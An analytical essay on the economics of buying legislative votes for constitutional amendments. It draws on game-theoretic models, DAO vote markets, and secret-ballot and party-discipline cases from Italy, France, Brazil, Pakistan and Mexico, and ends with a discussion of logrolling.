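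Dal Bó assumes a single buyer. Competing offers from a rival buyer end free capture, but Dal Bó finds that it can survive if the rival faces even a small cost of entry. Many contests have only one side. Chen and Zápal (2021), in *Sequential Vote Buying*, cite research that found one-sided lobbying on about a fifth of the issues it covered, and a median of one active lobby on trade bills in the US Congress between 1999 and 2014.

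### Plain offers that also come cheap

A contract that pays extra for decisive votes is hard to explain in a hallway conversation. Simpler offers can make votes nearly as cheap, because the price a member will accept depends on what he expects the others to do.

Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994), in *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, imagine five legislators and a lobbyist who wants a law worth 14 to him. Each legislator loses 10 if the law passes, since voters blame the whole chamber, and 5 if he votes yes and it fails. When everyone expects the others to vote no, the lobbyist must pay three members 5 each. The total of 15 is more than the law is worth to him, so the law fails. When everyone expects the others to vote yes, each will lose 10 however he votes, so he will vote yes for almost no payment. The lobbyist should therefore spend his money persuading members that the law will pass.

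If the law is worth 80, it is certain to pass. Members know the lobbyist could afford the 15, so nobody expects resistance to succeed, and he pays almost nothing. An autocrat facing the same total loss of 50 would demand at least 50. Rasmusen and Ramseyer see the same pattern when a dictator's generals would all like to be rid of him but each obeys because the others do.

A higher threshold raises the amount the lobbyist must be able to pay, though he still pays almost nothing. With 100 legislators and the same cost of 5 for backing a failed law, he is sure to win if the law is worth 255 to him under a bare majority, or 335 under two-thirds.

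In the published version of *Sequential vote buying* (Chen and Zápal 2022), a leader approaches members one after another. Suppose three members would each lose 10 from a policy and the leader needs two of their votes. If the policy is worth 25 to the leader, the first member knows that she could afford to buy the other two votes. Refusing would only delay the policy, so if he is patient he sells his vote for almost nothing, and the next member reasons the same way.

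If the policy is worth only 15 to her, she can't pass it by promising to pay after it passes, because two members at 10 each would cost more than she stands to gain. If she pays up front, she gives the first member his full 10. She can't recover that money, so paying another 10 for a second vote would still be worthwhile to gain 15. Each remaining member sees that she can turn to the other, so one of them sells for almost nothing, and she spends about 10 in total.

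With promises, the leader succeeds when the policy is worth more to her than the combined losses of the least-opposed members whose votes she needs. In the chamber with 45 supporters and 55 opponents, a lone buyer had to spend 21 for a bare majority and 253 for two-thirds. If the opponents' prices were their losses from the policy passing, the leader would only need to value the policy at more than 21 or 253, respectively, and she would pay almost nothing under either rule.

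In both of these models, members know what the others stand to lose. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, assume that each member knows only his own loss. They also assume that members settle on whichever voting pattern is worst for the buyer, so pessimism among members can't explain a low price. Three members vote, two must vote yes, and each has a loss between 0 and 1. A buyer who approaches only two members needs both, so each knows his vote may well be decisive. To be sure of their votes, she must offer each of them 1, the largest possible loss, and she spends 2 in total.

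If she approaches all three, a member's yes vote changes the outcome only if exactly one of the other two accepts. Suppose members accept when their loss is below some cut-off *c*. The chance that exactly one of the others accepts is then 2*c*(1 − *c*), so a member whose loss is exactly *c* has an expected loss of 2*c*²(1 − *c*) from voting yes. This is at most 8/27, reached at *c* = 2/3. If she offers each member slightly more than 8/27, the offer exceeds this expected loss at every cut-off, so all three accept. She spends about 8/9 in total, less than half of what two votes cost her.

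Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that such a buyer should always pay at least about one and a half times as many members as she needs, or everyone if the chamber is too small. Under a two-thirds rule, she should pay practically the whole chamber. A buyer may therefore want an oversized coalition even without a rival, because each extra vote makes the other members think their own votes matter less.

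If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in a chamber of 100, the formula gives a total price of about 4.1 for 51 votes, 5.7 for 67 and 6.9 for 75. Unanimity costs 100. Going from 51 votes to 67 raises the price by about 40%, but it is still tiny compared with the members' combined losses of about 50.

### Why political spending is so small

The economist Gordon Tullock noticed that interest groups win favours worth far more than they spend to get them. Dal Bó cites American data showing benefits that averaged about 10,000 times the spending. Rasmusen and Ramseyer give the example of Mario Biaggi, a New York congressman who received Florida holidays worth $3,000 after helping to save an enormous Brooklyn dockyard from bankruptcy. In the 1790s Georgia legislators took bribes of about $1,000 each to sell 35 million acres of state land for $500,000, and all but two of those involved lost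 their seats at the next election.

These models predict that legislators who can't coordinate will sell their votes for less than they lose by selling. Rasmusen and Ramseyer think this helps explain why legislatures ban bribery, since members who would get so little for their votes have little to lose from a ban. But prices can also be low because the next legislature may repeal the law, or because the buyer approaches only members who nearly agree already. Scruples are a poor explanation, because they would raise the price of the votes still for sale. The known cases are also a skewed sample, since they come mostly from deals that went through. The practical lesson for an amendment is Chen and Zápal's, that a low price does not show that opposition was weak.

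### Votes on open sale

Bribery in legislatures is usually secret, so good price data are rare. Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, provide some. Their members hold digital tokens and vote, usually with one vote per token, on how to run a piece of software or spend a common fund. Many DAOs record votes on a blockchain, a public ledger that a network of computers maintains. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) notes that smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, can carry out a vote purchase and check that the seller delivered, so sellers don't have to rely on the buyer's reputation for paying.

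Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, has a DAO of this kind. A service called LobbyFi pays holders of Arbitrum's token, ARB, for the use of their votes and sells those votes as a block to one buyer at a time. Colebrander and Nave report in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* that when someone clearly stands to gain from a proposal, LobbyFi generally charges 1% of the expected gain. One buyer got 20.1 million votes for less than $150, CryptoSlate reported in *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*.

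In spring 2025 the DAO elected three members of an oversight committee from 12 candidates. LobbyFi asked 5 ether, Ethereum's currency, for its block of votes, and estimated in its forum post *OpCo* that a seat would pay about 66 ether over the year. A user paid the 5 ether, about $10,000, and cast 19.3 million votes for a candidate who said he had not asked for them. Buying the tokens that carried those votes would have cost over $6.5 million. He came fourth with 26.3 million votes, 14.4 million short of a seat, according to the tally in Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo*.

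That autumn a security firm, blockful, bought LobbyFi's votes for 1.4 ether to test the election for Arbitrum's Security Council, which can make emergency changes to the network. Blockful announced the purchase, and delegates who had kept votes in reserve used them to push it out of the top six. *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, blockful put the price of a guaranteed seat at 30 million ARB, or about $8.5 million.

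Both blocks were cheap, but neither was big enough to decide the result. Colebrander and Nave count about 26 million Arbitrum votes on such platforms, compared with nearly 200 million cast on major proposals. The remaining votes might cost far more. In 2022 two organisations that had lost about $21 million in a theft wanted another DAO, Tribe, to reimburse the victims. They pledged over $9 million to Tribe's token holders, about ten cents a token, and won a vote that had previously gone narrowly against reimbursement.

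Votes also keep their price when each one changes the result a little, because a buyer cannot get them cheaply by persuading holders that their votes won't matter. Holders of tokens in Curve, a currency exchange, vote on how to divide newly issued tokens among trading pools, and the pools' backers pay them for support. *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model* (2023) found that votes followed the payments closely. A pool's share of the votes fell below 0.8 times its share of the payments only once.

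Like legislatures, DAOs have open votes and fixed thresholds, but their members have far less to lose by selling their votes. They have no constituents, and sales like those on LobbyFi happen in public. Many sellers sell their votes before they know what the question will be. LobbyFi's buyers also pay nothing extra for decisive votes, so these sales don't test Dal Bó's contract. Power is often more concentrated than in a parliament. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found that the ten largest holders had over half the voting power in 81% of the DAOs it surveyed, and a holder that large can hardly believe that its vote doesn't matter.

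The Arbitrum prices are therefore good evidence that people with nothing at stake will sell a vote for a tiny fraction of its value to the buyer, but weak evidence about legislators who would have to explain the vote to their constituents.

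## Votes that cannot be verified

LobbyFi's customers could watch their rented votes being cast on a public ledger, which a secret ballot would prevent. Ferejohn (2010), in *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*, takes the prevention of bribery and intimidation to be the main reason for secret voting, from a Roman law of 139 BC to the ballots that American states adopted in the late 19th century. Secrecy is supposed to deter bribery because buyers pay only for votes they can check, and they cannot check secret ones. Neither premise always holds, and both are especially weak in a legislature.

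### Secrecy that a member cannot give up

A post on the technology blog Freedom to Tinker distinguishes weak secrecy, which lets voters keep their ballots private, from strong secrecy, which prevents them from proving how they voted even if they want to.

Weak secrecy does little against a buyer, who can pay those who show her their ballots. Anyone who voted yes will show his, so she can infer that those who refuse voted no. Cicero proposed this kind of secrecy for Rome, where citizens would vote in secret but could show their ballots to aristocrats to win favour. Ferejohn suspects that the wish to please the aristocrats would in effect have controlled the votes.

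It must therefore be impossible for a member to prove how he voted, so that he can take the money and vote no. A buyer who knows this has no reason to pay for his vote. The member can also lie safely to someone who threatens him, as Princeton CITP's *Soft Coercion and the Secret Ballot* points out.

*Preventing Coercion in E-Voting* defines the stricter terms that designers of electronic voting systems use. Privacy means that the system does not reveal who cast which vote. Receipt-freeness means that the voter gains nothing he could use as proof of how he voted. Coercion-resistance means that he can vote as he likes while appearing to meet the coercer's every demand, even if the coercer deals with him before, during and after the vote. A legislature needs coercion-resistance because party officials are in the building all day.

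Legislatures have seldom come close to making votes impossible to verify. In the early 1840s, French deputies voted on important questions by dropping a white or a black ball into a box. Some let others see the ball, and journalists and fellow members published unofficial lists of how each deputy had voted, according to Coniez (2010), in *The debate on public ballot in the French Parliament (XIXth century)*. Today a member can photograph his ballot paper, a buyer can ask each member to add a different small mark, and a party minder can stand where he sees the pen move. To prevent all this, a chamber would have to keep phones out of the voting booth, reject papers with extra marks and keep everyone but the voter away from the booth.

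Even then, the tally can reveal how members voted. A result of 100 to 0 proves how everyone voted. If the result is 95 to 5 and all 100 members claim to have voted yes, 95 are telling the truth, and a buyer who pays them all wastes only a twentieth of her money. If Zimbabwe's Assembly had voted in secret with the same 216 to 42 result, and every member had claimed to have voted yes, about 84% would have been telling the truth. The oversized coalitions that protect a buyer against a rival therefore also weaken secrecy.

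### What a buyer can still check

The result of a secret vote is public, so a buyer can still promise members money if the measure passes, though she must then compensate 67 of them in full. Dal Bó notes that this helps a buyer short of cash, because she owes nothing unless the measure passes. If she promises to pay for yes votes instead, she may owe money even when it fails.

Vardy and Morgan (2007), in *On the Buyability of Voting Bodies*, model the secret ballot as a rule that forces buyers to pay for results instead of votes. In the published version, Morgan and Várdy (2011) conclude that secrecy is effective when buyers compete and much less so when there is only one buyer.

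Here is one way this can happen, in an example that is not theirs. A chamber has 100 members, and 67 votes are needed. Voting yes troubles each member's conscience as much as losing 40 would, and none cares about the result. The rival, if there is one, will spend up to 1,000.

| Buyer's cost | Open vote | Secret vote |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2,680 | 2,680 |
| Rival with 1,000 | 6,941 | 69,680 |

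A buyer with no rival promises 40 to each of 67 members. When the vote is secret, she pays them if the measure passes. Each of the 67 votes yes as long as he expects the other 66 to do the same, because his own vote then decides whether he gets the money.

With a rival and an open vote, she does best by paying all 100 members about 69 each, so that the rival would have to turn 34 of them. If the vote is secret, a member who thinks the measure has votes to spare can follow his conscience, vote no and still be paid, so she cannot rely on more than 67 yes votes. The rival then has to turn only one member, by secretly promising him the whole 1,000 if the measure fails. To guard against this, she must promise 1,040 to each of the 67.

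Secrecy is so effective here because members care about their own votes, while the buyer can pay only for the result. Vardy and Morgan (2006), in *Corruption, Competition, and Contracts*, find that buying votes is cheap when the buyer can pay for the same thing voters care about, and extremely costly or impossible when she cannot. If members cared only about the result, those she had paid enough would want the measure to pass and would have no reason to vote no, so she could build her cushion again.

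Secrecy, like a high threshold, therefore gives the least protection when nobody will pay to stop an amendment.

The most dangerous contracts in these papers depend on both the member's own vote and the share of the chamber that voted yes. They let the buyer who moves first win for almost what she would pay without a rival. Suppose votes are open, members are indifferent, and the buyer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, rising to 30 pennies if fewer than 80 members vote yes. To block the measure, the rival must keep 34 members voting no, each of whom could get 30 by switching back to yes. That costs at least 1,020, more than the rival's limit of 1,000, so the rival stays out and the buyer pays 100 pennies. With plain offers she would have paid about 2,940. By contrast, contracts that depend on both a member's vote and the result are no better for a buyer than contracts that depend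 on the vote alone.

A secret ballot rules out the 30-or-a-penny offer, because the buyer cannot tell who voted yes. She could still pay everyone according to the tally. Dal Bó finds that intricate schemes of this kind can work for very little money, but they may fail if members vote at random. Every member also has to know the whole scheme, which is much easier to explain to 100 legislators than to an electorate. A chamber could prevent such schemes by announcing only whether the measure passed, but then few people could check the count.

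### Paying members to stay away

A buyer can see who turned up to vote even when the ballot is secret. Morgan and Vardy (2012), in *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot*, find that paying people to abstain is never a buyer's best plan when votes are open. Under a secret ballot, the best plan is to pay lukewarm supporters to turn up and lukewarm opponents to stay at home. More of the electorate then votes against its preferences than under open voting, and the election may cost less to buy.

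After New York introduced the secret ballot, direct vote buying fell sharply and parties began paying suspected opponents to abstain, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote Buying* (2023). Guenther recounts that Cox and Kousser documented the change from newspapers of the time. Heckelman later found that turnout elsewhere fell as the secret ballot was adopted. According to theories of party machines summarised in *The Machine Works* (2025), a machine should buy abstention from strong opponents but votes from weak ones. That plan requires some way of checking how people voted.

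How much an opponent's absence helps a vote buyer depends on how the threshold is worded. The chamber described earlier has 45 supporters and 55 opponents. If an amendment needs two-thirds of those present and voting, it passes when the yes votes are at least twice the no votes. Twice 55 is 110, so the supporters are 65 short. An opponent who stays away reduces that gap by two, and one who switches reduces it by three, so the buyer needs 33 absences or 22 switched votes.

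At the opponents' earlier prices of 1, 2, 3 and so on, buying absences is cheaper than buying yes votes if members will stay away for less than about 45% of what they would charge to vote yes. That is plausible, since a member can plead illness or a delayed flight. Under a secret ballot, absences may also be the only thing the buyer can check for each member. A quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, limits how many absences she can use. If it is half the chamber, 34 yes votes from 51 members present are enough to change the constitution.

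Where the rule counts all members, as in Zimbabwe, absences do not help this buyer, but they do help anyone paying to block the measure. They help a blocker more than they would if the rule counted only members present. If 75 of 100 members support an amendment, a blocker needs only nine of them to be absent. If only those present counted and all 25 opponents attended, the blocker would need 26 supporters to be absent.

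### What voters lose

A secret ballot hides a legislator's vote from his constituents as well as from the buyer. Dal Bó finds that whether secrecy is worthwhile depends on how the outcome cost compares with the voting cost, which here is the loss of office when constituents see a member vote for the measure.

He assumes that if a bad measure passes in secret, constituents cannot tell who is to blame, so they vote every member out. Losing office is then part of the outcome cost. In his committee of three, secrecy raises the price of capture if the voting cost is less than twice the outcome cost. Above that point, the price is the same under secret and open voting. Open voting then has an advantage, because constituents can remove the members who sold out and keep the honest ones, so the chamber improves over time.

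The assumption that voters punish everyone matters a great deal. They may instead blame nobody, especially if each member says he voted no. The table applies Dal Bó's reasoning to a single buyer who needs 67 votes out of 100.

| Each member's losses | Open vote | Secret vote, voters punish everyone | Secret vote, voters punish nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 100, voting 40 | 2,720 | 9,380 | 6,700 |
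| Outcome 10, voting 200 | 13,600 | 14,070 | 670 |

Members in the first row care more about what happens to the country than they fear their constituents, and secrecy makes them more expensive. Members in the second row hardly care about the measure and are restrained only by the fear of being seen. If voters punish nobody after a secret vote, secrecy cuts these members' price by 95%. The open-vote prices assume a buyer who can pay extra for decisive votes. If she can make only plain offers, an open vote costs her 9,380 in the first row and 14,070 in the second, and secrecy gains nothing in either.

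A voter in a general election answers to nobody, so he has no such voting cost and secrecy suits him. Legislators answer to constituents, and Dal Bó would keep their votes secret only if pressure from those constituents is weak or badly informed. He adds that open voting is strictly better if the buyer has a spy in the chamber, because a secret vote would then be visible to the buyer but not to constituents.

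An amendment that lengthens legislators' own terms belongs nearer the second row, because members gain from it and their voters are the main restraint on them. That favours an open vote. In Zimbabwe, however, open voting also exposed members to the threat of recall, so a secret vote would have weakened both the party's and the voters' influence over them.

### Legislatures that voted in secret

Italy used secret legislative voting the longest. Its 1848 constitution required a secret ballot for the final vote on every bill, and the lower house kept the practice until 1988, except during the Fascist period (Giannetti 2010, *Secret Voting in the Italian Parliament*).

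Members used the secret vote to hide their choices from voters as well as from the powerful. In April 1947, when the Constituent Assembly was writing the present constitution, deputies from small parties asked for a secret vote on removing a clause that made marriage indissoluble. A Christian Democrat accused them of concealing their views from a Catholic electorate. The Assembly removed the clause by 194 votes to 191, and it might well have survived an open vote.

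Secrecy also weakened the party leaders. By the 1980s Italy had coalition governments made up of rival factions, and a government could win an open vote of confidence and then lose a secret vote on the same decree. In September 1980 Francesco Cossiga's government won the open vote with 329 votes, got only 297 in the secret one and resigned. In June 1986 Bettino Craxi's support fell from 338 in the open vote to 266 in the secret one. Italians called the hidden rebels *franchi tiratori*, or snipers. In 19 sittings in early 1988 the Chamber held 317 votes, 288 of them secret, and defeated Giovanni Goria's government eight times on its budget.

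The snipers seldom acted from conscience alone. When a government fell, the factions could bargain for better posts or policies in the next one, which usually contained the same parties. The Communists, in opposition, offered to vote openly on Goria's budget if he accepted some of their amendments, including higher pensions. Giannetti describes no cash bribes, but the episode fits the models, since factions that could not prove any of their votes still benefited from the result.

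Party leaders restricted secret voting more to strengthen the government than to stop corruption. Deputies decided on the reform by secret ballot because the old rules gave precedence to secret voting. It passed with seven votes to spare, The Christian Science Monitor reported in October 1988. The reform made budget votes open, though members could still request secrecy on matters of conscience. The dispute returned during votes on a new electoral law and a constitutional reform bill, according to Biondi and Pellizzone (2015).

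France comes closest to being a case of a chamber that gave up secret voting to stop bribery. In the debates of 1843 and 1845, Odilon Barrot argued that secrecy tempted the government to use bribes to secure certain votes, and he recalled strange results that had aroused public suspicion. Defenders of secrecy also feared government influence. Ministers handed out posts, decorations and local subsidies, and many deputies were state employees, so ministers could have used recorded votes to see whom to reward and whom to punish.

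Deputies rejected open voting by 201 to 193 in a secret ballot in 1843, then adopted it two years later with a compromise that let 20 deputies demand secrecy. Coniez thinks the main reason for the change was moral, since speakers kept linking the secret ballot with plots and treason and some deputies did not dare defend it. Both sides cited bribery as one argument among several.

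## Whether cohesive parties are harder to buy

Party leaders in Italy wanted open votes partly so they could see which of their members had rebelled. When discipline makes a party vote as a block, a vote buyer can't win over its members one at a time, but she may need to win over only its leader.

### Thirty members who bargain as one

In a chamber of 100, an amendment needs 67 votes and 45 members already support it. Of the 55 opponents, 25 refuse all payment. The other 30 belong to one party, and each would lose 100 if the amendment passed. The buyer needs 22 of them.

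If the 30 members decide separately, Dal Bó's offer of a penny for a yes vote, plus 100 if that vote is decisive, wins them all for 30 pennies. A buyer who can make only plain offers pays 22 members 100 each, or 2,200, and the other eight lose 100 without compensation. Someone bargaining for the whole party will count all 30 losses and ask for at least 3,000. Rasmusen and Ramseyer likewise find that legislators who delegate their votes to one leader will not sell them for less than they lose. Members deciding separately may also vote yes merely because each expects the others to, which a leader can prevent.

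The party may get more than 3,000. Dal Bó shows that with binding fines for yes votes, members could extract everything the measure is worth to the buyer. A party already has something like these fines, since a rebel can lose his nomination and any office he holds.

If the amendment is worth 5,000 to the buyer, she and the party can divide a gain of 2,000. Rasmusen and Ramseyer consider an even split, which would give the party 4,000, but doubt that a bribed politician would usually get half the gain. Each counter-offer risks exposure, and he needs a reputation for honesty more than a lobbyist does, so he may take the first offer that covers his losses. In Abscam, an FBI sting, a congressman said in the morning that he wasn't looking for money and came back that evening for a briefcase containing $50,000. A party that bargains openly over posts or policy doesn't risk exposure, so it can hold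 out for more.

### What the leader stands to lose

This protection depends on the leader counting his members' losses as his own. If he decides alone and keeps the money, the payment only has to cover his own loss of 100 and the risk of being caught. The buyer then makes one secret deal instead of 22, and the party's whips deliver the votes.

| Who decides how the 30 vote | Plain offers | Offers that pay extra for decisive votes |
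|---|---|---|
| Each member, with no party | 2,200 | under 1 |
| A leader who counts every member's loss | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| A leader who counts only his own loss | 100 | 100 |
| Each member, when the leader refuses to sell and rebelling costs 60 | 3,520 | 1,380 |

The two middle rows assume that members obey their leader. The last row shows the price if the buyer bypasses the leader and pays members directly. A buyer who can reward decisive votes differently from other votes would rather pay 23 rebels 60 each than pay an honest leader 3,000. To prevent this, the party would have to impose a penalty worth more than 130 on each member who rebels.

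A leader who sells his party's votes can use the same punishments to deliver them. If voting yes would do members 40 units of harm with their constituents, a punishment of 60 for voting no would make them obey without payment. If the harm were 80, they would rather take the punishment, and he could not deliver their votes without further payment.

Discipline can also help the buyer when a rival will spend up to W to keep the constitution. Suppose the 45 supporters are firm and the 30 are indifferent. If the 30 are independent, the rival must turn nine of them, so the buyer pays all 30 a ninth of W each, or 3.3 W in total. If one leader controls the 30, she only has to pay him W to match the rival's largest offer. If the 30 form two parties of 15, the amendment needs both, so she must pay each leader W, or 2 W in total. If they form three parties of ten, it needs all three, and she must pay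 3 W.

Research on party systems is also mixed. Lindsay and Maloney (1988), in *Party Politics and the Price of Payola*, treat parties as bargaining agents for their members, but also as combinations of lawmakers whose votes are consistently cheap. Kunicova and Rose-Ackerman (2002), in *Electoral Rules as Constraints on Corruption*, argue that corruption is most likely under closed-list proportional representation, where party leaders rank the candidates. The published version, *Electoral Rules and Constitutional Structures as Constraints on Corruption* (2005), finds proportional systems more prone to corruption than plurality ones, partly because voters and opposition parties find it harder to monitor politicians. They study political corruption in general, so their finding is only indirect evidence about amendments.

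*Are parliaments with more parties cheaper to bribe?* (Bannikova and Tasnádi, 2015) gives more support to the idea that large parties make a parliament harder to buy. It models a 100-seat parliament of fully disciplined parties, each as likely to favour a bill as to oppose it, and averages over every possible division of the seats. Under simple majority, the buyer must win over an average of 37.2 seats with two parties, 29 with three and 13.5 with seven. With few parties, she often has to pay for more seats than she needs. Requiring a two-thirds majority raises the three-party average from 29 seats to 37.6.

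The pattern can reverse when parties are of similar size. Under a two-thirds rule, the buyer needs three parties on her side if there are four with 25 seats each, and four if there are five with 20 each. By the same method, the average number of seats she must buy rises from about 27 to 31. But Bannikova and Tasnádi assume that a party's price is proportional to its seats, which excludes a leader who sells his party's 30 votes for the price of his own. They also compared 172 countries and found only weak evidence that corruption increases with the number of parties.

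### Brazil's monthly payments

When Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president of Brazil in 2003, his Workers' Party (PT) held less than a fifth of the seats in Congress. Constitutional amendments need three-fifths of each house, so about two of every three votes had to come from other parties. By his second year, Lula had assembled a coalition of 12 parties.

A government would normally have held such a coalition together by giving its allies ministries and other posts. According to *A Great Leap Forward for Democracy and the Rule of Law?* (2016), a study of the scandal and trial, Lula had given the PT more than its share of these posts to win its hardliners' votes for pension and tax reforms. The government apparently paid its allies cash instead, about $12,000 a month each, or roughly 34 times the average wage. Brazilians called the scheme the *mensalão*, or big monthly payment.

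The payments became public in 2005 because Roberto Jefferson told a newspaper about them. He led the PTB, an allied party that the PT had abandoned over a kickback scheme at the postal service. He said the PT's treasurer had paid 30,000 reais a month to the Progressive Party and to members of the Liberal Party in 2003 and 2004. According to *Kupowanie glosow w Brazylii*, a page on the Polish government's anti-corruption site, he also said that people from the Progressive Party usually delivered the cash.

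Jefferson's party, the PTB, also raised money collectively. *Political Institutions and Party-Directed Corruption in South America* (2013) quotes an official who said the party had placed him and others in a state body to raise election funds, and that he did nothing without consulting it.

The PT said the payments were undeclared campaign money, which was also illegal. The Supreme Court rejected that defence and in December 2012 convicted 25 of the 40 defendants, including 13 legislators and José Dirceu, Lula's former chief of staff. The prison sentences totalled 283 years and the fines about $10 million. Prosecutors never charged Lula. In 2013 the court agreed, by one vote, to hear further appeals on counts where at least four of its 11 judges had voted to acquit.

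The convictions establish that legislators took money for support, but not that any particular amendment would have failed without it, because a monthly payment buys general loyalty. Opponents of the 2003 pension amendment asked the Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal) to annul it because a deputy who voted on it had been part of the scheme. Justice Cármen Lúcia noted in a 2020 opinion that the court had rejected this argument in an earlier case (Supremo Tribunal Federal 2020).

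By buying support through parties, the PT avoided negotiating separately with every deputy. But a deal with a party leader is not necessarily safer than many deals with members, because the leader knows far more than any one member and can expose the whole arrangement if the buyer drops him.

### Two senators in Pakistan

In November 2025, Pakistan's government needed 64 of the Senate's 96 votes to pass the 27th Amendment. The amendment created a constitutional court above the Supreme Court and gave the president and the most senior officers lifetime immunity from prosecution, according to International IDEA's *Controversial constitutional amendment restructures executive, judiciary and military powers* (2025). It also made the army chief, Asim Munir, head of all the armed forces. Removing him takes a two-thirds vote of parliament, while a simple majority can remove the prime minister, according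 to Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025).

On 10 November, the day of the vote, ministers were still looking for votes because one of their senators was in hospital. Dawn's *Govt manoeuvres 27th Amendment passage through Senate* (2025) reported that the member in the chair allowed long speeches and then called a two-hour break, apparently to give them more time. Most of the opposition later walked out, and the amendment passed 64 to 0. Two opposition senators voted yes: Saifullah Abro of the PTI, the party of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan, and Ahmed Khan of the religious party JUI-F. Any senator in the majority could have defeated the measure by abstaining, so Dal Bó's cheap offer would not have worked here.

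These reports contain no mention of a payment to either man. Abro told the Senate that he had voted only for Munir. He also alleged that ten members of his family had been abducted during the passage of the previous amendment, in 2024, and that his party had not come to their rescue. He then announced his resignation, and the Senate's chairman, Yousuf Raza Gilani, replied, "We will make you a senator again." The promise came after the vote and does not prove an earlier deal.

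Chatham House also reports speculation about a larger bargain, in which the president's party got immunity for him and the prime minister's party got the army's guarantee that the government would survive. If this is true, party leaders delivered most of the 64 votes as blocs. Only the army's guarantee would be a side payment, because the immunity is in the amendment itself.

Under Article 63-A of Pakistan's constitution, a senator who votes against party policy on a constitutional amendment can lose his seat. The bill returned to the Senate with changes on 13 November. By then JUI-F had expelled Khan, and the PTI's leader in the chamber argued that Abro had both resigned and defected. Gilani said he had received no written resignation and let both men vote. The bill passed by 64 to 4, with the same 64 supporters as before, according to Business Recorder's *27th Amendment* (2025). Without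 the two defectors it would have had 62 votes and failed.

The rule failed to stop the defections because the penalty came after the vote. The chairman who let the defectors vote again had also just promised one of them a new seat. A senator who expects to get his seat back needs little extra payment to risk losing it. Such rules can also strengthen a leader who has sold his party's votes, because they punish the members who resist him. In Zimbabwe, recalls removed elected opposition members from parliament.

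### Mexico's small allies

Mexico's governing party, MORENA, got its last few Senate votes from outside its coalition. By late August 2024 it had taken two senators from the PRD, a small left-wing party, and was one vote short of two-thirds, according to the headline of an El País report that Saavedra Herrera cites. It later got the missing vote. The opposition as a whole had enough seats to block amendments, but it could not keep all its members.

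MORENA then depended on its two partners, the Labor Party (PT) and the Green Party (PVEM). Even before any vote, their resistance to cuts in party funding and legislative seats stalled a commission that President Claudia Sheinbaum had set up in August 2025 to redesign the electoral system. When she sent her bill to Congress anyway, it fell 71 votes short in the Chamber of Deputies. LatinNews' *MEXICO* (2026) reported that the two parties' support for her narrower bill was also in doubt as the Senate vote approached. The Labor Party made her drop a plan to move the recall vote on her presidency to the 2027 elections, when she could have campaigned on the same ballot. In May, she scheduled it for 2028.

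The allies could get clauses removed but not added. In the same month, the Labor Party and some opposition members tried to make interference by organised crime a ground for annulling an election. MORENA's coordinators said the text already covered it, and the Senate rejected the proposal 79 to 43. Saavedra Herrera finds that the allies blocked outright only the reform that threatened their own seats and funding. They had let through the October 2024 reform that stopped the courts from reviewing amendments, so their veto protected the constitution only where their own interests were at risk.

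### Parties the buyer cannot replace

Suppose a ruling party has 58 of 100 seats and its two allies have six and five. Under a bare majority rule it needs neither ally. Under a two-thirds rule it needs both, because the three parties together have 69 votes and losing either ally would leave fewer than the required 67. If an amendment is worth 3,000 to the three parties together and they divide the gain equally, each gets 1,000, which is about 17 per seat for the ruling party and 200 per seat for the smallest ally. The two-thirds threshold therefore gives the smallest necessary ally the most bargaining power for its size.

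A party loses that power if another party can replace it. In *On Legislative Lobbying under Political Uncertainty*, Tyutin and Zaporozhets (2017) describe a buyer who looks for the cheapest set of parties that reaches the threshold and pays each only its reservation price. If the ruling party could also turn to a five-member opposition party, neither small party could ask for much more than its own losses.

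A two-thirds majority costs the most to buy when the buyer needs several parties and cannot replace any of them, each leader answers to members who share the loss, and someone the buyer does not control penalizes rebels before their votes count. None of the three countries met all these conditions. Brazil's government could buy support from many small parties, Pakistan's penalty came too late, and Mexico's opposition lost its blocking minority through a few departures. The buyers in all three cases were governments, which could offer posts as well as money. An outside buyer with only money to offer would have fewer ways to reward rebels and more reason to look for a leader willing to sell.

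## Vote trading and package deals

A party whose votes a government cannot replace often asks for a change in another law instead of money, which makes the exchange a logroll. According to *Logrolling in an Institutional Context*, a case study of US food stamps, members of Congress from farm districts supported food aid for cities, and urban members voted for farm programmes in return.

In a compromise on one issue, by contrast, the two sides alter the measure until enough members prefer it to no change. If a president wants a seven-year term and the opposition wants five, six is a compromise. Claudia Sheinbaum compromised when she dropped the cuts that her small allies feared. If the opposition accepts seven years in return for an elected mayor in the capital, that is a logroll. If its leader accepts seven years in return for a bank transfer, that is a cash sale. The transfer benefits only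 him, while the longer term and the elected mayor also affect people who took no part in the deal.

Members can swap votes on separate measures or combine the measures into one text and vote on it once. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, call the swap explicit logrolling and the single text implicit logrolling. A swap depends on trust, because a member whose measure passes first can then vote against the other one. A single text removes that risk because everything in it passes or fails together.

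### Trades that help everyone

The economists Buchanan and Tullock defended logrolling in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), arguing that a simple vote ignores how strongly people feel. A member who passionately opposes a measure counts for no more than one who mildly favours it. Both can gain if the mild supporter votes against the measure in exchange for the passionate member's vote on something else.

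Suppose Ruth, Simon and Tara must agree unanimously before they can build a road or a school.

| | Road | School | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Simon | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Tara | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Without a trade, Simon vetoes the road and Ruth vetoes the school. If they trade, both projects pass and all three members are better off.

When three legislators decide two issues by majority rule, no vote trade can help all three. A trade matters only if it reverses what the majority wanted on both issues. Each reversal hurts two members, which makes four losses among three people, so at least one member loses on both issues.

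A third issue makes it possible. Suppose each of three members wants a road to their own farm, worth 5 to that member after tax and costing each of the others 2. Each road on its own would lose two votes to one.

| Roads built | Ruth | Simon | Tara |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruth's and Simon's | +3 | +3 | −4 |
| All three | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Ruth and Simon can trade votes to get two roads that Tara helps pay for but doesn't use. If they include her in the deal, all three are better off than with no roads, but Ruth and Simon are worse off than if they had left her out.

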